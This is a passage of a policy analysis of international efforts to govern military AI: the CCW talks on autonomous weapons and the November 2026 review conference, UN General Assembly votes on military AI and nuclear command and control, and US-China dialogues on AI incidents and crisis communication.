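The draft of December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The wording seems to cover a system whose sensors, software and launcher are in different places. But the weapon must perform all three tasks, so the description excludes a missile that follows a target chosen by its crew and a decision-support system that waits for approval. It includes the armored-vehicle drone. The United States called the final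 characterization a particular advance because consensus on one had "long eluded" the group. The characterization is much broader than China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, but it identifies the weapons under discussion without banning them.

The report affirms that humanitarian law applies, and it sets out related prohibitions and regulations. France considered the prohibitions clear and said the report confirmed the two-tier approach. Panama stressed that the elements are not binding and cannot weaken existing duties, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

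The final text requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. In 2025 the group had debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Reaching Critical Will, 2025), a phrase that would allow the degree of control to vary with the situation. Italy said that under the final text people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly." Indirect control might mean that a commander sets a drone's targets, time limit and search area before launch and approves nothing afterward. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying the requirement.

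**Reducing risks.** Risk-reduction measures cover a weapon's whole life cycle. They rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Their legal status was disputed. The draft of March 2026 presented them as steps states would take "in addition to their legal obligations." Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from an international coalition of campaign groups, asked negotiators to delete those words so that the measures could become duties. France listed subjects that still needed work, including the technical details of testing, legal reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

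The March draft kept the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine and referred to a "chain of human command and control," as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes. If an autonomous drone destroyed a bus, its commander could not simply blame the software, but investigators would still have to determine whether the commander, the operator or the developers were at fault. France said that putting accountability into practice needed further discussion.

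The final text disappointed supporters of a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the negotiations, later reported that the United States and Russia had removed a number of safeguards (NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026). The final text still had some value, since every party, including the main military powers, had accepted one description of the weapons and a requirement for control and human judgment. It recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

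### What states wanted from the review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on November 16, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. They wanted states to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. A proposal to conclude a protocol by 2028 had broader support.

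By the middle of the week, campaigners had counted 98 states in support. Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, overstates this a little, because the count included states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A year before that, 42 states had made a similar joint statement. Support was clearly growing, although the counts do not measure exactly the same thing.

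The United States sought a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Its delegate had said in September that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate also suggested more sessions each year, specialized subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice to build confidence. The legal questions are real and technical, but they do not explain why the text had to be non-binding. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier treaties, dismissed the five-year plan and said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

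Russia held that existing law is sufficient. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own methods. India also preferred further discussion to a treaty and warned against "stigmatization" of new technology.

Britain, France and Germany were willing to negotiate while leaving the legal form open. The Guardian, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, places them closer to the American position, among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's September statement fits the first description better. In it, France said the new mandate could be for negotiations on an instrument, but that it would work with others on one that everyone could accept.

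China was more open to new law than the United States or Russia. Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This second-hand account does not distinguish the states that supported a protocol from those that were only willing to accept one, but it is consistent with China's earlier statements. In September China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, without asking for a treaty or setting a deadline. It had also proposed a legal instrument in 2022. China therefore seems to have been willing to accept a protocol but did not lead the campaign for one. It would also give up little by supporting a protocol that used China's own narrow definition.

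### Russia's objections and the final night

The consensus rule applies to a conference's procedures as well as its results, so a state can delay a debate without arguing against the proposal. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported the day before the opening that diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

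Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. Russia also blocked the agenda. Its objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and much of the work moved behind closed doors. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were seeking wording everyone could accept. On the last day, Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several countries that are not parties.

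Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the proposed mandate.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
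| Friday night | First a "protocol," then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate," with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By 2:00 a.m. the supporters of a treaty had given up the promise of a binding text, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate." The head of its delegation is said to have claimed that Moscow's instructions did not allow negotiations of any kind. Other delegations could not check this and had little time to wait for new instructions. They could accept the weaker wording or go home without a mandate.

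Russia could have declined to join any protocol the conference produced, but it still had reason to prevent one. A protocol that most states accepted would create a standard for judging Russian weapons and could make buyers more reluctant to import them. The consensus rule lets a state block rules for other countries as well as for itself, which helps explain why Russia calls the CCW the best forum for the subject and considers discussions elsewhere counterproductive.

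### What the two-year mandate requires

The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21. It gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The group will meet on March 1–5 and August 30–September 3, 2027. States will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has drafted it, and the group can make a recommendation.

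"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" here, but it does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty in 2024. The noun matters more, because the cybercrime committee had instructions to write a convention, while the Geneva group has to write only an "instrument."

The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked for elements and not a complete text. But the group will have ten days of formal meetings in 2027, as in each of the previous three years. In that time it must turn general statements into rules, fill the gaps that France listed and prepare for the argument about legal form. Even if the group finishes a draft, any party can object to making it binding.

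Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, saw it as proof that diplomacy can still produce results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had wanted a legally binding instrument and had said in September that more discussion alone would not be enough. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

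The Swiss assessment is fair as a comparison with the 2023 mandate, particularly since the week might have ended without an agreement. The ICRC judged the outcome against the growing use of such weapons, and by that measure it was poor. States have not even formally started the negotiations that the ICRC and the UN secretary-general had wanted them to finish by 2026. The Associated Press quoted Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

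### A treaty outside the convention

States that want a binding ban could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as they did for anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban, which they had yet to negotiate. Supporters of the ban completed the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus. The United States asked for exceptions, including for its mines in Korea, and withdrew from the talks when other states refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

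Without the main military powers, the other states were able to write a clear ban on anti-personnel mines. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The treaty also made mines less acceptable among some states outside it. The United States never joined but used almost none for many years. But it supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Russia, also a non-member, has laid them there in large numbers. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have now left the treaty because they fear an attack.

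A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's proposed ban on using them to target people, which is unlikely to survive a consensus negotiation with Russia and the United States. It could also require tests, time limits and accident records. Members could refuse to buy weapons that broke the rules, and arms companies that wanted their business would have to adapt. Negotiators could use the elements of September 2026 as a first draft and restore the paragraphs the group had deleted.

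The main drawback of a treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel is that it would not bind many of the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. Members that fight alongside American troops would need rules for joint operations, as they have under the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Members that expected an enemy to use autonomous weapons would also find them harder to give up than mines, because software can keep a drone attacking after jamming has cut its radio link.

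Compliance would be harder to check too. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that selects its own targets. A member could keep its drones and promise not to install such an update, while secretly preparing one for a war. Exchanging information or inspecting control software might reduce this risk, but armed forces would be reluctant to reveal how their weapons work.

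Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW as a possible middle course. It allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, so the majority could start negotiations over Russia's objection. But the article also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia might still be able to block the result.

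Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW, and some former military officers want states to consider doing so. Supporters of binding rules are divided on this. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate in September but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with different military capabilities. If other states share that view, a separate treaty would begin with fewer supporters than the 98 that campaigners counted in Geneva.

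## Military AI at the UN General Assembly and Security Council

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a text there as Russia did in Geneva. It has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, on military AI in general since 2024, and on AI in nuclear command and control since 2025. All passed by wide margins, but none is binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

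### What a majority vote can do

Most of the work takes place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members. It votes on drafts in October and November, and the full Assembly votes on them some weeks later, usually with a similar result. Disagreement is normal, and 49 of the committee's 63 drafts went to a recorded vote in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

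A General Assembly resolution can only recommend action to governments, but it can instruct the UN's own staff to write a report or organize a meeting. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Russia have not.

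On December 1, 2025, the Assembly voted on all three AI subjects on the same day.

| | Military AI | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear command and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | The Netherlands and South Korea | Austria | Mexico |
| For | 167 | 164 | 118 |
| Against | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Abstaining | 5 | 7 | 44 |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
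| China | For or not voting | Abstained | Not against |
| India | For or not voting | For or not voting | Not against |

Some entries for China and India are imprecise because the UN's meeting summary lists the states that voted against each text and those that abstained on the first two, but not those that voted in favor.

### Military AI beyond weapons

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought military AI as a whole to the Assembly in 2024. Their draft encouraged states to address its opportunities and challenges from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. It also listed dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the technology to armed groups. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records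 that the committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

The resolution also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. His report, published in 2025, recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states. The second resolution took a smaller step, calling for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 for governments to discuss the report's conclusions, existing and new proposals for rules, and what to do next. The text had 63 co-sponsors when the committee took it up, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

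The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology." Three days of talks without decision-making power are far from centralized control, but the United States objected to where such talks might lead. UN processes tend to grow. The Assembly's work on cybersecurity began with small expert groups in the 2000s, expanded into a working group for all members in 2019, and became a permanent body in 2026. It has still produced only voluntary norms, so the example gives more reason to expect that military AI talks would continue than to fear that they would lead to control.

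The exchanges opened on June 15, 2026. They could cover decision-support systems and military logistics, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out. States that have not joined the CCW could take part on equal terms. Because the exchanges were informal, participants did not have to agree on a text. According to Just Security's summary of Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, the discussions "add a new forum" on global governance and norms in this field.

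The UN's disarmament office had to summarize the exchanges for the Assembly session that runs from September 2026 to September 2027. It is unclear from public accounts up to early December 2026 whether states have agreed to a further round. A second set of informal talks would probably repeat the first, whereas a working group with a mandate could draft, for example, a common format for reporting accidents.

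### Autonomous weapons

Austria has led the yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first, which asked the secretary-general for a report on states' views, passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favor. The 2024 resolution, which passed by 166 votes to 3, set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to states outside the CCW.

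In 2025 the Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to work toward completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations," and encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Stop Killer Robots reports that Austria and 30 co-sponsors tabled the text and that the committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States changed sides on this text too.

Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, and Poland were among the states that abstained in the full Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. Poland had co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean text on military AI, so it seems to have been comfortable with a general discussion but not with one that pointed toward limits on particular weapons. That would be understandable for a country that fears a Russian attack. India opposed the 2023 text on autonomous weapons but not the 2025 one. This change probably carried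 little risk for India, because the 2025 resolution left any negotiation to the CCW, where India can block the result.

In October 2026 the committee approved the next resolution with 163 votes in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in its vote a year earlier. A few weeks later, the CCW review conference gave its expert group two more years to continue drafting but did not promise a treaty.

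The contrast makes Russia and the United States look more isolated than they are. By the campaigners' own count, 98 states at the conference supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 governments that voted for the resolution were not on that list. Some may not belong to the CCW or may not have attended the conference, while others probably saw the resolution as a harmless call for more talks. The vote shows that very few governments object to UN attention to autonomous weapons, but it is weaker evidence of how many would accept a ban.

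### AI in nuclear command and control

Mexico proposed the 2025 resolution on nuclear command and control, which Klare describes as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in this area. The operative text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), opens by demanding that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated those weapons. It also encourages states to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure human control.

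The text demanding human control over nuclear systems received much less support than the other two. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the full Assembly. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan, therefore voted against it.

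The six may have opposed the resolution because of its link to disarmament. It treats human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are gone, and the nuclear powers generally resist texts that imply a duty to give them up. The Trump administration's dislike of UN rules on AI would also explain the American vote, but not the British and French ones. The votes do not mean that the six want machines to launch nuclear weapons, since Britain, France and the United States had all endorsed the similarly broad nuclear clause in the REAIM text from Seoul a year earlier.

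A president can order a launch without using AI but still rely on software to filter radar signals, estimate a missile's path and route messages between bases. The resolution covers all of these command, control and communications systems, but its operative demand does not say how an officer must control a filter that processes thousands of signals a second. The officer could check its output against a second sensor, approve each change to the software, or have the power to switch it off. A government could claim to comply by choosing any one of these, and other governments would have no way under the demand to find out which it had chosen.

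*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), calls the resolution a cautious move toward reducing risks, limited mainly by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The same divide was evident on December 4, 2026, when the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons because of the risks of AI, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend (Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026)). Public accounts of the General Assembly's 2026 session do not make clear whether it has adopted a successor to Mexico's resolution.

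### The Security Council

The Security Council held an open meeting on AI and international security on September 23, 2026. Fu Cong repeated China's position on human control and called for action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, according to 中国军网. At another Council session on AI a year earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm."

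Security Council meetings on military AI let governments state their positions to the countries that could act on them. But all five permanent members are developing military AI. The United States and Russia have voted against even non-binding texts in the General Assembly, so neither is likely to let the Council impose limits on its own forces.

Armed groups are a more promising subject, because no permanent member wants them to have better weapons. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that bar terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to criminalize the supply of autonomous weapons to armed groups and to control exports of specialized targeting software.

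AI would be harder to contain than uranium, though, because anyone can download an open model and small drones use parts sold to hobbyists. A resolution of this kind would also not constrain the permanent members' own armies. It might still be worth having, since it could reduce a danger that the Geneva talks are not well placed to address, but it would not help prevent a clash between two major powers.

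### AI bodies that leave out the military

The UN has also created two larger bodies on AI, both limited to civilian uses. One is an independent scientific panel. The Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 over strong American objections (AP, 2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

Separating civilian from military AI lets states that refuse to discuss their weapons still cooperate on education or health. But the same faults can appear in both kinds of system. The panel could study why chatbots state false things with confidence, but its mandate does not allow it to investigate the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Armed forces can still learn from the panel's general findings on reliability, but no equivalent group of UN scientists is assigned to examine targeting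 software, automation bias in combat or AI in missile warning.

A Russian draft in November 2026 also excluded military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). It supported the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57 despite American and European objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). More than 40 states abstained. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December (Kommersant, 2026). Russia thus accepted a narrow majority vote on civilian AI within days of insisting on consensus for weapons in Geneva.

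China has also won majorities in the Assembly. By December 4 the Assembly had again approved China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which China Radio International (2026) presented as a rebuke to countries that build technological barriers. The resolution supports China's campaign against export controls but does not set rules for military AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai does not appear to fill the gap either. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organization's purpose as promoting AI development and governance, particularly for developing countries. When the organization was founded in July 2026, China promised 5,000 places in training and seminar programs over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.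 None of these concerns armed forces. The organization's members could perhaps add military subjects later, but the United States would be unlikely to accept rules for its forces from a body that China founded and hosts.

UNIDIR, a research institute, has come closest to filling the gap. In the summer of 2026, it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five major nuclear powers helped fund the center. In October, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI within the center, voluntary guidelines for companies, and a project on misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR's director, Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

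The funding is encouraging, since the United States and Russia are paying for work on a subject they voted against discussing in the Assembly. It also suggests that they accept work that doesn't commit governments to anything, since a research center can publish a test method or bring engineers together without requiring any government to use the results. The guidelines for companies could have a more direct effect, because a firm decides what the software records and how it displays uncertainty early in a system's development, long before a diplomat or military lawyer sees it.

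### Would a new UN process help the Geneva talks?

Many foreign ministries have only one or two diplomats who follow weapons and AI. If the Assembly created a working group that met for several weeks a year, those diplomats would have to prepare for it, for the CCW meetings, and perhaps for another REAIM summit. Large countries could staff all three, but small countries, which tend to support stricter rules, might have to choose which to attend.

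A second forum can also give governments an excuse not to negotiate. A government could say in Geneva that the Assembly should first settle definitions or principles, then say in New York that Geneva should do so first. Russia has used a version of the latter argument, calling the CCW the best forum while preventing it from starting negotiations.

There is little sign so far that the Assembly's work has weakened the Geneva talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that more states came to support negotiations based on the expert group's text in the year after the May 2025 New York consultations on autonomous weapons. The consultations did not prevent this increase, though they may not have caused it. The yearly resolutions have also made it harder for governments to oppose the talks quietly, since each of them has to vote in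 public.

The risk of duplication depends mostly on the new group's subject. If it took up autonomous weapons, it would compete with the CCW for time and attention, and the states that prefer consensus would probably boycott it or try to weaken it. If it dealt with decision-support systems, accident reporting and the protection of military data, it would cover problems outside the CCW's mandate. The Iran war and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship suggest that these problems are at least as urgent as autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea could use their next resolution to limit the group to these subjects.

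The Assembly would also be a useful fallback for the CCW. If the expert group finishes a draft in 2028 and Russia blocks it, the majority could take the text to the Assembly, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. That prospect might persuade some reluctant governments to compromise in Geneva, where they can still influence the wording. It would have less effect on Russia, which could stay out of the treaty in either case. The fallback would work only if enough of the 163 governments that voted for a resolution were also willing to vote for binding rules.

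## US–China talks on AI, nuclear weapons and crisis communication

The United States and China can reach agreements with each other without the consensus the Geneva talks require. Their direct talks produced a short statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The published wording on the dialogue and the channel does not mention military systems.

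### Geneva, May 2024

Fudan University traces the official talks to the meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry.

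The two governments issued separate accounts and announced no substantive agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the session to "setting up the table." The two sides planned a second round but had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in wording that both governments published. The two leaders also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which is close to the language of China's papers.

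China had been reluctant to make such a statement. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (July 2024) explained that the United States had already committed in 2022 to human involvement in all critical decisions on nuclear use, and had made a similar pledge with Britain and France. China might therefore have seemed to be making Washington a promise and getting nothing new in return. It agreed to the statement four months later, and neither government has publicly explained what changed.

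The statement covers only the decision itself. Before and after that decision, there are several steps in which armed forces could use AI.

| Step | Possible use of AI | Does the 2024 sentence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Filter radar and satellite signals | No |
| Assess the threat | Estimate whether the objects are missiles and where they will land | No |
| Prepare options | Rank possible responses | No, as long as a person chooses |
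| Decide | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes; a person must do this |
| Carry out the order | Check and route messages | Only if the software could launch without an order |

Suppose software predicts with 97% confidence that 20 missiles will land in 12 minutes, and ranks immediate retaliation as the first option. If a president approves the recommendation two minutes later, both governments could say that a human controlled the decision, although nearly everything the president knew came from the software. The Seoul REAIM text included actions that inform a nuclear decision, in an attempt to cover such cases, but China did not endorse it.

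Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's CISS, says in its collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. To extend the statement, he recommends breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks in each, and looking for red lines that both countries could accept. One such red line could require a second, independent sensor to confirm any AI-generated warning.

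Sun would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. Breaking Defense (2025) carried a similar proposal, which noted that Britain and France had already made comparable statements and urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out implementation and verification. Verification would be harder to get than more signatures, because no government is likely to let a rival examine its nuclear command software. The statement has some value without verification, since each government can cite it when its own officers or contractors propose more automation, but it gives neither side new information about the other's systems.

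### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

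The plans that emerged over the summer mainly concerned commercial technology. Asia Times (2026) expected the main topics in September to be the risks of the most advanced AI models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that some Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

The weekend before Xi's state visit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at this eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first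 dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only under the trade mechanism.

The leaders held talks at the White House on September 24. Kelly and colleagues wrote the next day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House published a list of outcomes that included the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese government confirmed both on September 26. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' wording on AI.

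| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The information about a memorandum between the militaries comes from the Chinese statement. Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that the militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, says both governments announced faster work on military crisis communication but attributes news of the memorandum to China's foreign ministry.

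"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI." Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass people at almost everything. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would exclude every failure of military AI described so far, including the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The White House probably did not intend such a narrow meaning, but officials deciding whether to send an alert would need a clear definition.

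Xi also said that AI must remain under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This was Xi's own remark, whereas the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons was a joint commitment. His statement covers far more technology than the 2024 sentence, but it does not specify any decision that people must make.

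### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of the speech, adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

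Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They were friendly in public, but new American restrictions on AI chips had caused friction beforehand (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Little has been reported about what Trump and Xi decided on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and said that they discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The report is weak evidence of a new commitment because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and does not list the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. He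 could oppose global rules and still accept a few bilateral ones, but neither government is known to have published any.

It is unclear from public accounts up to early December whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. The leaders had little time in their own conversation for questions such as how to test a model, so it was not a substitute for the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is a mild reason to doubt that a full session took place, though officials may have met privately.

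Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour on November 19. It was the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders, and they discussed nuclear arms and Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The meeting was an opportunity to ask Russia to join the 2024 statement, as Sun had suggested, but there is no clear public sign that anyone did. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

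### Do the agreements cover military systems?

The AI dialogue could cover military systems, since the published texts do not exclude them, but its leaders, Bessent and He, are responsible for economic policy. They can discuss how companies test their models but have no authority over naval drones or missile-warning centers. Neither government has announced a role for its defense ministry.

Bessent and He already meet often, and their staffs know each other, so the AI talks did not have to wait for a new institution. But a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would be busy with tariffs or might stop meeting.

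The memorandum is the more natural place to address military AI. It is unclear whether the two militaries have signed it, and they have not published a text. Its importance would depend on how much it adds to existing arrangements, which include a 2008 telephone link between the defense ministries and a 2015 annex on crisis notification.

A memorandum could help with military AI without mentioning it. For example, a rule requiring each side to explain a dangerous encounter within an hour would apply whether a pilot or a program had caused it. The rule would help in a case like the collision between an uncrewed boat and a patrol ship described earlier. It would help less with errors inside a headquarters, which the other side may never see.

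### How an incident channel would have to work

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent has said it is for "serious" ones. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments would have to answer four questions before the channel could work in a crisis.

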